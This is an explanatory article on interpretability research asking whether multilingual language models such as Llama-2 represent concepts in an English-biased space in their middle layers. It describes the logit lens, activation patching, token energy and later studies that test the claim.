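# The input, concept and output space account of transformer layers, and the evidence that the concept space is biased toward English

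## Background: what a language model computes at each layer and how it can be read

The input, concept and output space account is a hypothesis about how a multilingual language model gets from a prompt to an answer, whether or not the two are in the same language. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *Do Llamas Work in English?* after studying Llama-2, a family of open models that Meta released in 2023. They suggested that the early layers build a representation of the input, the middle layers work with abstract concepts, and the last layers turn the result into words of the required language. They also made a more contentious claim, that the concepts lie closer to English than to other languages. Researchers still dispute whether this bias is in the models or comes from the methods used to study them. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing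 Artifact?*, applied several methods to the same models and found that the results differed between methods.

### From a prompt to a next token

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token can be a common word, a fragment of a rarer word, a punctuation mark or a single character. Llama-2 has a fixed vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Tokens don't always correspond to words, and each model splits text in its own way. One version of Llama 3.1 splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). Llama-2 has a single token for 花, the Chinese character for "flower", but represents characters missing from its vocabulary as sequences of bytes.

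A prompt from the Llama-2 experiments can serve as the example from here on:

Français: "fleur" - 中文: "

The characters 中文 mean "Chinese", so the right next token is 花. (In the experiments, four solved examples of the same pattern come before this line, which is how the model can tell that the task is translation.)

The model first looks up each token in a learned table and replaces it with a vector, a long list of numbers called its embedding. In the smallest Llama-2 model the vector has 4,096 numbers, in the largest 8,192. It then passes through a stack of layers, 32 in the smallest model and 80 in the largest, and each layer adds something to it:

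h(j) = h(j−1) + f(h(j−1))

Here h(j) is the hidden state, the vector for one token position after layer j. Some papers call it a latent or an activation. The first hidden state, h(0), is the embedding, and f is the function a layer learned in training, which differs from layer to layer.

The formula omits the hidden states at all earlier positions, which f also takes as input; it never takes in those at later positions. Attention brings in information from the earlier positions, and a feed-forward network then processes the result at each position separately. In the example, the model predicts the next token from the hidden state at the last position, where the token is a quotation mark. The embedding of a quotation mark contains nothing about flowers or Chinese, so attention has to bring that information in from earlier positions, layer by layer.

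After the last layer comes the unembedding, a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The model rescales the final hidden state to a standard size and takes its dot product with every row, which gives each token a score, or logit. A token scores high when its row points in roughly the same direction as the hidden state. The softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing by the total:

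P(token) = e^score(token) / (sum of e^score over the whole vocabulary)

Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with scores of 5 for 花, 3 for "flower" and 1 for "fleur". The softmax would give them probabilities of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%.

Entropy measures how spread out such a distribution is. It is the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over all tokens, where p is a token's probability, and it is measured in bits. One certain token gives 0 bits, two equally likely tokens give 1 bit, and four give 2 bits. The invented distribution above has an entropy of about 0.64 bits, compared with 1.58 for three equally likely tokens, so it is a fairly confident prediction. With 32,000 tokens, the maximum is just under 15 bits. Wendler and colleagues measured around 14 bits in the early layers of Llama-2, which means the distributions there were close to making no prediction.

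### Four ways to examine a hidden state

A model normally applies its unembedding once, after the last layer. The *logit lens* applies it to a hidden state from an earlier layer to see which next token that state would predict if the remaining layers added nothing. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020 in a post on GPT-2 called *interpreting GPT*. The unembedding can be applied at any layer because hidden states all have the same length, but the result may not be meaningful. A network could rotate its vectors at each layer and still compute the same outputs, yet the lens would produce gibberish. The post gives two reasons why GPT-2 does not do this: each layer only adds to the hidden state it receives, and training penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. In GPT-2, the early layers gave nonsense or crude guesses, and the middle layers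 often gave something close to the final answer. On the "fleur" prompt, the lens shows "flower" in the middle layers of Llama-2 and 花 at the end. The lens gives only a partial readout. A token that ranks first at one layer may disappear later, as Lincroft and colleagues warn, and information that the model uses in later layers may never show up as a top-ranked token.

The *tuned lens* adds a correction before the unembedding. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, started from the observation that models may represent the same feature differently at different layers, so that the final unembedding can misread an early hidden state. For each layer they trained a matrix A and a vector b, and computed

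TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(Ah + b)

while leaving the model itself unchanged. Training adjusts A and b until the resulting distribution lies as close as possible to the one the model produces after its last layer. The corrected lens predicted the final output better than the plain one in every model family they tried. It too is a readout, but what it reads depends on what they trained it to match. The final answer to the "fleur" prompt is Chinese, so the training pushes the correction towards Chinese even where the hidden state looks English. Wendler and colleagues chose the plain logit lens for that reason.

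*Activation patching* changes a hidden state during the computation to test its effect on the output. A researcher runs the model on the "fleur" prompt and saves the hidden state at the last token after, say, layer 20. The second prompt is identical except that it has "neige" ("snow"), for which the right answer is 雪. The researcher runs the model on this prompt, replaces its layer-20 hidden state at the last token with the saved one, and runs the remaining layers. If the answer changes from 雪 to 花, the copied state was enough, in that setting, to carry the meaning "flower". If the answer stays 雪, the information that mattered was somewhere else, perhaps at an earlier position that later layers read through attention. A single swap is weak evidence, so experimenters repeat the test over many layers, positions and pairs of prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim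 and Nanda, 2024) lists "interchange intervention" and "causal tracing" among the other names for the procedure. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes variants that overwrite the state with zeros, an average or random values. These variants come closer to testing which states the model needs.

A *steering vector* is a vector v that a researcher adds to the hidden states at some layer in order to push the output towards a topic or a language:

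h′ = h + αv

The number α scales the added vector. One simple way to get a language vector is to run the model on many Chinese texts and many French ones, average the hidden states for each language, and subtract the French average from the Chinese. If adding this vector makes the model answer in Chinese where it would have answered in French, then that direction can control the output language. Steering is an intervention, like patching, but it supports a slightly weaker conclusion about how the model normally works, because patching inserts a state that the model produced on some prompt, whereas steering with a large enough α can create a hidden state that no ordinary text would produce.

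The distinction between readouts and interventions matters because much of the debate concerns the *latent language* of a hidden state, meaning the language that a probe assigns to it, whatever language the prompt is in. Bayazit and colleagues treat every such assignment as an estimate that depends on the probe. This seems right, because a hidden state is a list of numbers and a label such as "English" comes from the rule used to read it.

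### Why people suspected English

The suspicion began with the training data. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, ran a language detector over the text on which they had trained the models and published the shares:

| Language | Share of Llama-2's training text |
|---|---|
| English | 89.70% |
| Unknown (partly program code) | 8.38% |
| German | 0.17% |
| French | 0.16% |
| Chinese | 0.13% |
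| Russian | 0.13% |

Llama-2's training corpus contains almost 700 times as much English as Chinese. But the corpus has two trillion tokens, so even languages with small shares have a lot of text. Wendler and colleagues estimate 3.4 billion tokens of German and 2.6 billion of Chinese. These estimates are rough because the published percentages appear to count documents, not tokens, but they make it less surprising that Llama-2 can handle Chinese at all.

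These proportions are for a model from 2023. *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025) reports that 8% of Llama 3's training data was in languages other than English. The developers of many other models have published no breakdown, so *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) estimates the mixtures by having each model generate 100,000 pieces of text and counting the languages. Llama-2 is one of the few models on which this method can be checked. Its estimated ranking of languages matched the published one fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.80 for the two sizes tested (1 would be a perfect match).

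The other reason for suspicion was that several groups had found models did better on non-English tasks when someone first translated the prompt into English or told the model to reason in English before answering. If adding a step through English helps, perhaps the model already uses English internally. By 2023 this idea had reached the press. Wendler and colleagues quote an ERR News article by Rait Piir in which the machine "thinks in English and translates the conversation at the last moment into Estonian".

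A mostly English training corpus makes an English bias likely but doesn't show what form it would take. The benefit of translating prompts into English first is arguably evidence against the model working in English internally. If the model already turned every prompt into English, translating it beforehand should help very little, unless the model's own translation were poor. Because neither observation settles much, researchers had to examine the hidden states.

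### Earlier work on multilingual BERT

Researchers had already studied hidden states in multilingual BERT (mBERT), a 12-layer model that Google trained on the Wikipedias of 104 languages. mBERT is an encoder, an older kind of model that fills in missing words using the text on both sides, whereas Llama-2 writes text from left to right. mBERT's training included no labels for the language of a text or for which sentences were translations of each other.

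Multilingual BERT aligned its representations of different languages. In *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019) took 5,000 pairs of translated sentences and averaged the hidden states in each sentence to get one vector per layer. At each layer, they added the average difference between the German and English vectors to each English vector, then checked whether the nearest German vector belonged to the correct translation. It did more than half the time outside the bottom layers. Accuracy fell in the last few layers, possibly, they suggested, because the model needs language-specific information there to predict the missing word.

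In *First Align, then Predict*, Muller, Elazar and colleagues (2021) replaced the learned weights of two layers at a time with random ones, trained the model on a task in one language, and tested it in that language and others. For grammatical parsing with English as the training language, randomizing layers 1 and 2 lowered the score by 0.96 points on English and by an average of 15.77 points on the other languages. Randomizing layers 11 and 12 barely changed the English score and raised the score on the other languages by a point. Unfamiliar text could not explain the gap, because in a further test, randomizing the bottom two layers lowered the score by 0.91 points on English literature and by 5.82 on French. This suggests that the lower layers align the languages. When Muller and colleagues compared the hidden states of sentences and their translations, the similarity rose up to layer 5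 and then declined.

Wendler and colleagues give a fair but simplified summary of the research on encoders, in which early layers are language-specific and later ones share a language-agnostic space. *How Language-Neutral is Multilingual BERT?* (2019) concluded that the representations are "not very language-neutral", and that each language shifts all its sentence representations in roughly the same way. This fits the German experiment, which worked only after Pires and colleagues had added such a shift. *It's not Greek to mBERT* (2020) found that words cluster by language far more strongly in the last layer (a score of 80.5%) than in the embeddings (35.5%). So mBERT's later layers share a structure across languages but still clearly encode the language of the text, and the languages separate again near the end.

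This rise and then fall in similarity looks much like the three stages that Wendler and colleagues later proposed for Llama-2. The measurements could not show a bias towards English, because they record how close a sentence lies to its translation, and two languages can lie close together without either being the centre.

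## The Llama-2 experiments behind the account

The similarity measurements on mBERT could not single out English, so Wendler and colleagues used the logit lens to build a measurement that could. The lens gives probabilities for tokens rather than languages, and many tokens belong to several languages. For example, the token "an" is common in English, French and German. If "an" ranks first halfway through a French prompt, there is no way to tell which of these languages it represents.

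To solve this, they wrote prompts with one obvious next word, chosen so that its English version and its version in the required language begin with different tokens. They could then record how probable each word in a pair, such as "flower" and 花, was at each layer. They did this for all three sizes of Llama-2. The 7B, 13B and 70B models have 7, 13 and 70 billion learned numbers and 32, 40 and 80 layers, respectively.

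### Three kinds of prompt

The "fleur" prompt comes from the translation task. Its last lines are:

Français: "neige" - 中文: "雪"

Français: "montagne" - 中文: "山"

Français: "fleur" - 中文: "

Two more solved pairs, for "virtue" and "seat", come before these lines. Wendler and colleagues made one prompt per word and drew the four solved examples at random from the other words. Their main results pool the 353 prompts that have German, French or Russian words and Chinese as the target. They also ran all the other pairings of these four languages and English.

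The repetition task keeps the layout but has Chinese on both sides:

中文: "山" - 中文: "山"

中文: "花" - 中文: "

Here the model only has to copy, which it could do without representing the meaning of 花. Going through English would serve no purpose, so the task is a useful comparison for the other two.

In the cloze task, the model fills a gap in a sentence after seeing two solved examples. When the answer is "flower", the sentence describes something that people often give as a gift and that grows in gardens. GPT-4 wrote the sentences in English, and DeepL, a machine translation service, translated them into the other languages. Traces of English phrasing in the translations may therefore have biased the model towards English words. The translation task doesn't have this weakness because it uses no sentences.

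### Choosing the words

Chinese was the cleanest case because it has no spaces between words and Llama-2 has single tokens for many Chinese words. Wendler and colleagues found 139 Chinese words, mostly nouns, that are single tokens in the vocabulary and have single-token English translations. The probability of such a word is roughly the probability of its token.

For the other languages, they translated the same words with DeepL, using the cloze sentence as context so that ambiguous words would be translated in the right sense. They then discarded every word that starts with the same token as its English counterpart. The French "photographier", for example, starts with "photo", as "photograph" does, so a high probability for "photo" would not have distinguished French from English. They also discarded words that DeepL translated differently with and without the sentence.

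| Language | Words | Words that are a single token |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 139 | 139 (100%) |
| Russian | 115 | 15 (13%) |
| German | 104 | 45 (43%) |
| French | 56 | 31 (55%) |

French has the fewest words left after filtering, presumably because it shares so much vocabulary with English. The filter was necessary, but it means the French results come from a small sample that lacks the most English-looking words.

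### From token probabilities to a score for each language

Most of the Russian words and more than half of the German ones take several tokens, and even a single-token word can be split in other ways. The score for a language therefore adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that could begin the right answer:

P(language) = sum of P(next token = t) over every t in Start(w)

Here w is the correct answer in that language, and Start(w) is the set of tokens that can begin it. For "flower", the set contains "flower" and its prefixes "flow", "fl" and "f", each with and without a leading space. For 花, it contains the character's own token and the token for the first of the three bytes that encode it.

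As an invented example, suppose that at some layer the lens gives 0.60 to "flower", 0.08 to "flow", 0.02 to "fl", 0.08 to 花 and 0.01 to the byte. The English score is then 0.70 and the Chinese score 0.09. The remaining 0.21 belongs to tokens that fit neither word, so the two scores don't have to add up to 1. When both are near zero, the hidden state doesn't point to the right answer in either language.

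This way of counting may include some probability that belongs to other words, because the token "f" can also begin "forest", and the first byte of 花 also begins about 4,000 other Chinese characters. Counting several tokens doesn't produce a high probability by itself, though. If all 32,000 tokens were equally likely, the eight tokens for "flower" would together get 0.025%.

### English in the middle, Chinese at the end

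All three models showed the same pattern on the translation and cloze tasks. The English and Chinese scores stayed near zero through the first half of the layers. The English score rose sharply around the middle layer and later fell. The Chinese score grew slowly, overtook the English score, and rose steeply in the last five layers. In the translation task, the source language's score was zero at every layer.

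The entropy of the predictions was high in the first half of the layers and dropped steeply just as the English word's probability rose. By that point the lens was giving most of the probability to very few tokens, so the English word led by more than a small margin. Entropy then stayed low, rising slightly while probability moved from the English word to the Chinese one, as expected when two words briefly share it.

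The rise of English came about halfway through the layers in every model size, after roughly 16 layers in the 7B model and 40 in the 70B model. The turning point therefore depends on the model's total depth. If the early layers did a fixed amount of processing, one might have expected it to come at about the same layer in both models.

In these two tasks, Wendler and colleagues found the same order when the target was German, French or Russian instead of Chinese, including for pairs such as French to Russian, in which neither language is English.

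All these curves are averages over prompts, so an average English score of 0.5 could mean that every prompt scored 0.5, or that half scored 1 and the other half 0. The averages show that English leads in the middle layers overall, but not whether it does so for every word.

### Copying, Estonian and a second model family

Wendler and colleagues report one exception in their main set of languages, which occurred in the repetition task. When the models copied Chinese words, the Chinese score rose together with the English one or faster. When they copied German, French and Russian words, English still came first, but by less than in the other tasks.

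It is odd that English came first even when the task was to copy a German word. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the model may need some understanding of meaning to recognise that the task is copying, which is possible, but they didn't test it. They suggest that tokenization may explain the Chinese exception, since every Chinese word in the set has its own token, whereas the model has to assemble most of the Russian words from several tokens.

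After comments from peer reviewers, they added a test on Estonian with the 7B model. Llama-2 saw very little Estonian in training, and only one of the 99 Estonian words in the test is a single token. The three tasks came out quite differently:

- In translation, the model gave the right Estonian word much less probability at the end than it gave the right word in the other languages. The order was still the same, with English in the middle layers and Estonian only in the last ones.
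- In the cloze task, the model failed completely, with a success probability of 0% after the last layer. In the middle layers, where the lens showed English words, the Estonian answer had a probability slightly above zero. Wendler and colleagues suspected that accepting synonyms, or having human experts write the sentences, might have improved the result.
- In repetition, Estonian behaved like Chinese. Its score overtook the English one in the middle layers.

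The translation result extends the pattern to a language with very little training data. The cloze result isn't evidence for or against the pattern, because we can't tell how a model would reach the right answer if it never does. The repetition result shows that whole-word tokens can't fully explain why the 7B model copies Chinese without a clear English phase. Estonian is also an exception, even though it has the smallest share of single-token words of all the languages tested and Chinese has the largest.

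The other addition was Mistral-7B, which the French company Mistral AI released in 2023. Wendler and colleagues ran the three tasks on it in Chinese and got results consistent with those for Llama-2. In their appendix they take this as a sign that the findings are universal. That is far too much to conclude from one more English-dominated model of the same generation. Elsewhere in the paper they call it "initial evidence", which seems about right.

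### A path through the English words

Wendler and colleagues mapped how the 70B model processed individual German-to-Chinese translation prompts. They used multidimensional scaling, which places points on a flat surface so that the distances between them match a given list of distances as closely as possible. The points were tokens and hidden states. A hidden state had a short distance to the tokens it made probable under the logit lens. The team set the distance between any two tokens, or any two hidden states, to the same large constant to push them apart. They then connected each prompt's hidden states with a line in layer order.

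The tokens on the map fell into an English cluster and a Chinese one. The English words ended up together because the same hidden states made them probable. Similarity between their vectors played no part, since all the tokens started at the same distance from one another. This suggests that the intermediate hidden states that lead to 山 ("mountain") raise the probability of English words in general, as well as that of "mountain".

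The lines passed through the English cluster before reaching the Chinese cluster. The map shows the detour on the paths of single prompts, which an average could have hidden. It isn't independent evidence for a detour, because it comes from the same lens as the curves.

### Token energy

The logit lens can't detect any part of the hidden state that lies at right angles to all the output vectors (the rows of the unembedding), because that part adds nothing to any token's score. Later layers can still use it.

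Strictly speaking, no direction in Llama-2 is completely invisible in this way, because the 32,000 output vectors together cover all 8,192 dimensions of the 70B model. They cover them unevenly, however. When Wendler and colleagues ranked the directions by how much the output vectors vary along them, the top 25% accounted for half of the total variance and the top 54% for four fifths of it. A hidden state can therefore lie mostly in directions that matter little for the next word. To measure this, they defined the token energy E of a hidden state h:

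E(h)² = [ (1/v) × Σₜ cos²(h, uₜ) ] / [ (1/v²) × Σₛ Σₜ cos²(uₛ, uₜ) ]

In this formula, v is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, uₜ is the output vector of token t, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Squaring it makes opposite directions count as much as identical ones, which makes sense because a strongly negative score also affects the prediction.

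The numerator is the average squared cosine between the hidden state h and all the output vectors. The denominator is the average squared cosine over all pairs of output vectors. An energy of 100% means that the hidden state lines up with the vocabulary as well as a typical output vector does, and 0% means that it is at right angles to every output vector.

Energy measures how closely a hidden state aligns with the tokens' output vectors, relative to how closely those vectors align with each other. It can therefore exceed 100%, and an energy of 20% does not mean that a fifth of the hidden state is about words. Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens whose output vectors are 60 degrees apart, and a hidden state lies exactly halfway between them. The squared cosine between the hidden state and each token is 0.75. The average squared cosine over the four pairs of tokens (each with itself and with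 the other) is (1 + 1 + 0.25 + 0.25) / 4 = 0.625. So E² is 0.75 / 0.625 = 1.2, and the energy is about 110%.

Because energy is squared in the definition, changes also look smaller than they are. An energy of 20% means that the average squared cosine is 4% of the typical token's value, and an energy of 30% means that it is 9%.

Wendler and colleagues combined energy, entropy and the language scores for the 70B model translating into Chinese, and divided its 80 layers into three phases:

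| Layers | Entropy of the lens prediction | Token energy | Leading language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | low, about 20% | none |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | low, about 20% | English |
| 71–80 | low | rises from about 20% to 30% | Chinese |

In the middle row, the lens gives a nearly settled prediction, with only 1 to 2 bits of entropy. Surprisingly, the hidden state aligns with the vocabulary no better than it did in the first half, when the lens gave no meaningful prediction.

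The lengths of the vectors explain how both can be true. After rescaling, a hidden state in the 70B model has a length of about 90, and the average output vector has a length of about 1.5. A token's score is therefore roughly 137 times the cosine between its output vector and the hidden state. A cosine of 0.1 with "flower" gives a score of nearly 14. If every other token scored zero, the softmax would give "flower" a probability of more than 95%. But a cosine of 0.1 means that only 1% of the hidden state's squared length lies in the direction of "flower". The lens can therefore assign a high probability to an English word even when almost all of the hidden state lies in other directions.

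Energy stayed flat when English appeared around layer 41 and began to rise only around layer 71, when Chinese replaced English. This timing is a major reason Wendler and colleagues propose a concept space in the middle layers rather than claim that the model produces an English word and then translates it.

The energy levels are useful for comparing layers within one model but much less useful for comparing models. For German-to-Chinese translation, the plotted values range from roughly 25% to 35% in the 7B model and from roughly 10% to 20% in the 13B model, so there is no steady trend with size.

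### Limits of the design and a later repeat

Wendler and colleagues call the tasks "toy-like". In each one the model completes a pattern with a single common word, which is much simpler than writing a paragraph in Chinese or holding a conversation in Russian. They also examined only the first token of the answer. A choice of grammar or tone has no single English token to track, so the method can't test whether English influences it.

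Nearly all of the evidence comes from one model family. The method needs access to a model's internal numbers, which ruled out the closed models that most people were using. Wendler and colleagues also acknowledge that a hidden state can hold information besides a prediction of the next word, such as intermediate results that later layers will need, and that this information adds noise to their measurements. They say they understand little about the structure of the concept space in its full dimensions.

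The published curves are also limited to two languages, English and the language of the answer. They don't show whether Spanish or Italian words also gained some probability in the middle layers, so it is hard to say how far English stands out from other languages with plenty of training data.

Bayazit and colleagues filled part of this gap in 2026. They repeated the three tasks with the same kind of score and tracked the right answer in many candidate languages at once. Their translation set had 16,146 prompts across nine languages, none of them English, so any English that appeared came from the model or the method, not the prompt. They compared Llama-2-7B with two models trained to handle many languages, Aya-23-8B and Apertus-8B. On INCLUDE, a set of questions in 44 languages, Llama-2-7B answered 27.7% correctly, Aya-23-8B 40.1% and Apertus-8B 53.1%.

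Llama-2 again gave the English words fairly high probability across the layers. The English signal was weaker in Aya and weaker still in Apertus, where the target language's probability rose earlier and was more consistently the highest in the late layers. Copying gave the clearest signal in all three models. In the cloze task, the peaks were lower and probability was spread over more languages, especially in Llama-2 and Aya.

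Their scores separate the languages slightly less well than the original ones, because they kept words that begin with the same token in English and in the target language, so some of the probability they count as English may belong to Spanish or French. That could inflate the English score, but it is unlikely to explain the whole difference between Llama-2 and Apertus, since both models had to produce the same words. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) also finds English in the middle layers, with English function words peaking at layer 22 and then fading, although its prompts start from English. The original result has therefore held up on Llama-2, the model in which Wendler and colleagues found it, but the strength of the English signal varies considerably between models.

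## What the account claims about the three spaces

Wendler and colleagues proposed the three spaces to explain why the lens shows English before the target language in Llama-2. Their proposal goes beyond the measurements by also describing what the model does in each phase.

### What happens in each space

In the *input space*, the early layers build a fuller description of the text so far by joining the pieces of split words and combining words into larger units of meaning. On this account, these layers don't yet work directly on predicting the next token, so their hidden states are almost at right angles to the output vectors. Every token therefore gets a small score, and the lens gives a nearly uniform prediction.

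The uniform prediction is weak evidence for the claim about the input space, because the lens would also show a uniform prediction if an early state contained the answer in a form that the unembedding can't decode. Patching is a better test. The claim would be wrong if copying an early last-position state from one prompt into another also carried over the answer.

In the *concept space*, the hidden state represents a meaning. It lies near the output vectors of the words that can express that meaning, including synonyms and words in other languages. English words lie nearest, which Wendler and colleagues attribute to the amount of English in the training data. The state also holds information that doesn't directly favour any next word, such as the context and the language the answer should be in. Wendler and colleagues use this information to explain the low token energy.

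The account makes two claims about the concept space, and one could be true without the other. The first is that languages share the meanings represented there, which would be doubtful if a state for "flower" from a French prompt were useless in a Chinese one. The second is that these meanings are biased toward English. If that is right, English words should be closer to these states than words from other languages are. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports that shared representations form even in models without English or any dominant language, so sharing doesn't seem to require a bias toward English.

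In the *output space*, the last layers turn the concept into a word in the required language and discard information that the next token doesn't need, so token energy rises. Evidence that the middle layers had already determined the answer's language would count against this.

*Language Defaults Before Content* tests all three stages with patching experiments on passages that a model translated well in one direction and badly in another. The researchers copied the last-position hidden state from the good run into the bad one, one layer at a time. As a control, they copied a state from a good run on an unrelated passage, which could not supply the right content.

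In Gemma-3-4B, a Google model with 34 layers, the copied state had almost no effect before layer 15. When the good run was a translation into English, the output switched to English at layers 15 and 16, and the state from the unrelated passage caused this switch just as well. The copied state began to transfer content at layer 17. In a multiple-choice reading test, accuracy with the matching state was 22% at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17, while accuracy with the unrelated state stayed near the 25% expected from guessing. When the target language was not English, the output switched to it only at layer 24.

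The results fit the account well for the early and late layers, but less well for the middle ones. If the preference for English arises because concepts lie close to English words, it should appear together with the concept. Here it appeared a layer earlier, without any particular content. This doesn't refute the account, because the researchers changed only the last position, and the concept may already have been present at earlier ones.

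### A sphere with three axes

Wendler and colleagues illustrate the account with a sketch in three dimensions. Every output vector and hidden state lies on a sphere around the origin:

- The left–right axis is language, with English words on the left and Chinese words on the right.
- The front–back axis is the concept. In the sketch it is a scale of sweetness.
- The vertical axis is spare room for context and other information, including the target language.

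The word vectors all lie on the equator of a sphere, and the hidden state starts at the north pole, at right angles to all of them. The middle layers rotate it towards the concept, and the last layers move it along the equator to a word in the target language. English words score higher in the middle layers because their vectors have a larger concept component.

The vertical axis lets a hidden state encode that the answer should be in Chinese without pointing towards any Chinese word.

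A small calculation shows how the sketch produces an English phase. The numbers are invented for illustration. The coordinates are language, concept and context, in that order, and the vocabulary has only two words:

- "flower" has the output vector (−0.6, 0.8, 0).
- 花 has the output vector (0.8, 0.6, 0).

Suppose the middle hidden state is (0, 0.5, 0.87), scaled by 20 to give (0, 10, 17.4). The two scores are then:

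score("flower") = (−0.6 × 0) + (0.8 × 10) + (0 × 17.4) = 8

score(花) = (0.8 × 0) + (0.6 × 10) + (0 × 17.4) = 6

The softmax turns a difference of 2 into a ratio of e², or about 7.4 to 1, so the lens gives "flower" a probability of 88% and 花 12%. But the state's language coordinate is zero. English leads only because the concept coordinate is 0.8 for "flower" and 0.6 for 花.

The last layers then move the state to (0.8, 0.6, 0), which becomes (16, 12, 0) after scaling:

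score("flower") = (−0.6 × 16) + (0.8 × 12) = 0

score(花) = (0.8 × 16) + (0.6 × 12) = 20

花 is now hundreds of millions of times more probable than "flower". The lens would have shown "flower" turning into 花, even though the state never contained the English word as a separate step.

A different arrangement gives the same middle readout. Here the two words have equal concept coordinates, with "flower" at (−0.6, 0.8, 0) and 花 at (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the scaled state is (−1.67, 8.75, 17.9). The scores are again 8 and 6, but the state itself now leans towards English. The lens result alone can't show whether the state is neutral and the output vectors are uneven, or the state leans towards English and the output vectors are even.

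In a real model, Anthropic researchers found something like the neutral state with uneven outputs. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The researchers used a replacement model that approximates part of the original with *features*, units that often correspond to a recognisable idea. Of the 27 features in the groups they labelled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts. The multilingual features for saying "large" often had stronger direct effects on the English words "large" and "big" than on their counterparts in other languages. Answers in those languages depended more on features for saying a specific word in one language. Lindsey and colleagues describe "a multilingual representation in which English is the default output".

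Their evidence has limits. Only 10 of the 27 features were influential enough to appear in the simplified diagrams for all three prompts. The replacement model is also imperfect, and they report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### An English word or an English-leaning concept

English could serve as a pivot in two ways. In a *lexical pivot*, the model forms the English word and then translates it. In a *semantic pivot*, the model uses concepts that lie closer to English words than to words in other languages, without having to form the English word.

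A model that passes on only an English word could make different mistakes from one that passes on a concept. German has "Kran" for the machine on a building site and "Kranich" for the bird, while English uses "crane" for both. If a model translating "Kran" into Chinese passed on only the English word, it would lose the difference halfway and might sometimes answer 鹤, the bird. If it passed on a concept, it could keep the two apart even while the lens showed "crane" for both. Wendler and colleagues didn't run this test, but they mention words that cover two concepts as a promising subject for later experiments.

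The main evidence for the semantic pivot is that token energy rose when the Chinese word took over but not when the English word appeared. If the model had formed "flower" in the same way as it later formed 花, energy should have risen both times.

This is good evidence that the middle state isn't mostly an English word, but much weaker evidence that it contains no English word at all. A small component for one word could easily go unnoticed, because energy averages over the whole vocabulary and a single token has little effect on it. For example, adding a component just large enough for the lens to show "flower" (a cosine of about 0.1) to a state with an energy of 20% would raise the energy to roughly 22%.

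The same insensitivity may explain an apparent mismatch in the account. Wendler and colleagues write that early states are at right angles to the output vectors and middle states are not, yet they measured about the same energy in both phases. Both can be true if the middle states move closer to a few relevant words but not to the vocabulary as a whole.

Token energy could also miss a lexical pivot because it compares hidden states only with output vectors, and Llama-2 keeps its input embeddings in a separate table. A model that formed "flower" and then started again from it might represent the word in a form close to its input embedding. A semantic pivot explains the measurements better, but they don't rule out a lexical one.

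### Three hypotheses about the middle layers

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, divide the possibilities differently. They ask which kind of space a model operates in, and consider three answers:

- **An English-centred space.** The model makes its decisions in representations close to English, or to whichever language dominated its training.
- **A language-neutral space.** The representation of "cat" is the same as that of the Dutch "kat".
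- **A space set by the input language.** A Dutch prompt leads to Dutch representations and a French prompt to French ones.

They argue for the English-centred space and count the work of Wendler and colleagues as evidence for the language-neutral one. Wendler's group claimed that the languages share the concepts, but also that the concepts lean towards English, which this classification leaves out. Lindsey and colleagues more accurately describe the group's view as an intermediate position.

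The flower example shows why the position doesn't fit easily into the list. Its middle state has no language component, so the space is neutral in that respect, but the lens favours English by 7.4 to 1, which makes the space look English-centred. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) similarly proposes a shared space in which inputs with similar meanings lie close together, even across text, images and sound. It reports that researchers can interpret this space through the model's dominant training language. Researchers could interpret a space through English even if the space itself were neutral.

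Schut and colleagues also argue against neutrality on the grounds that steering vectors made from English text worked better than vectors made from text in the target language. They reason that a truly universal space would make all languages work equally well. This doesn't quite follow, because a model that handles English best may form a cleaner estimate of a concept from English sentences even if the concept belongs to no language. The advantage for English could therefore come from how the model maps text into the space.

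Schut and colleagues also suggest ways to reconcile the findings. A model may encode a concept in several forms and use only some of them when it writes. One-word answers and open-ended sentences may also draw on different processes. In their data, nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, while many grammatical words did not. They take this as partial support for language-specific representations. The three hypotheses may therefore each hold for different words.

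### Four meanings of "closer to English"

The disagreement is partly about words. "Closer to English" can mean at least four things, each of which needs its own measurement:

| Meaning | What a researcher would measure |
|---|---|
| English is easier to decode | Which language's words a lens makes most probable |
| The states lie nearer to those of English text | Distances between hidden states from different languages |
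| The computation depends on English-specific parts | What changes after removing those parts |
| The answers carry English habits | The wording and grammar that the model prefers |

The logit lens decodes a hidden state by comparing it with the output vectors of words. Another method measures how near the state is to the hidden states the model produces on English text. Bayazit and colleagues applied both methods to the same states. For nearness, they fitted a statistical model at each layer with one cluster per language, then checked which cluster each state resembled. The logit lens assigned much more probability to English than the clusters did, and the clusters assigned more to the language of the task. The gap was largest in moderately multilingual models such as Llama-3.1. A state can therefore decode as English without being close to the states produced on English text.

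The reverse is possible too. If "flower" and 花 in the example swapped concept coordinates, so that 花 had 0.8, a Chinese prompt could produce exactly the same middle state as an English one, and the lens would decode both as Chinese. What is "easier to decode" also depends on the decoder. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) describes two lenses of the same type applied to the same hidden state, from a Chinese prompt for the capital of the UK. The lens fitted on English text gave "London", while the one fitted on Chinese gave 伦敦.

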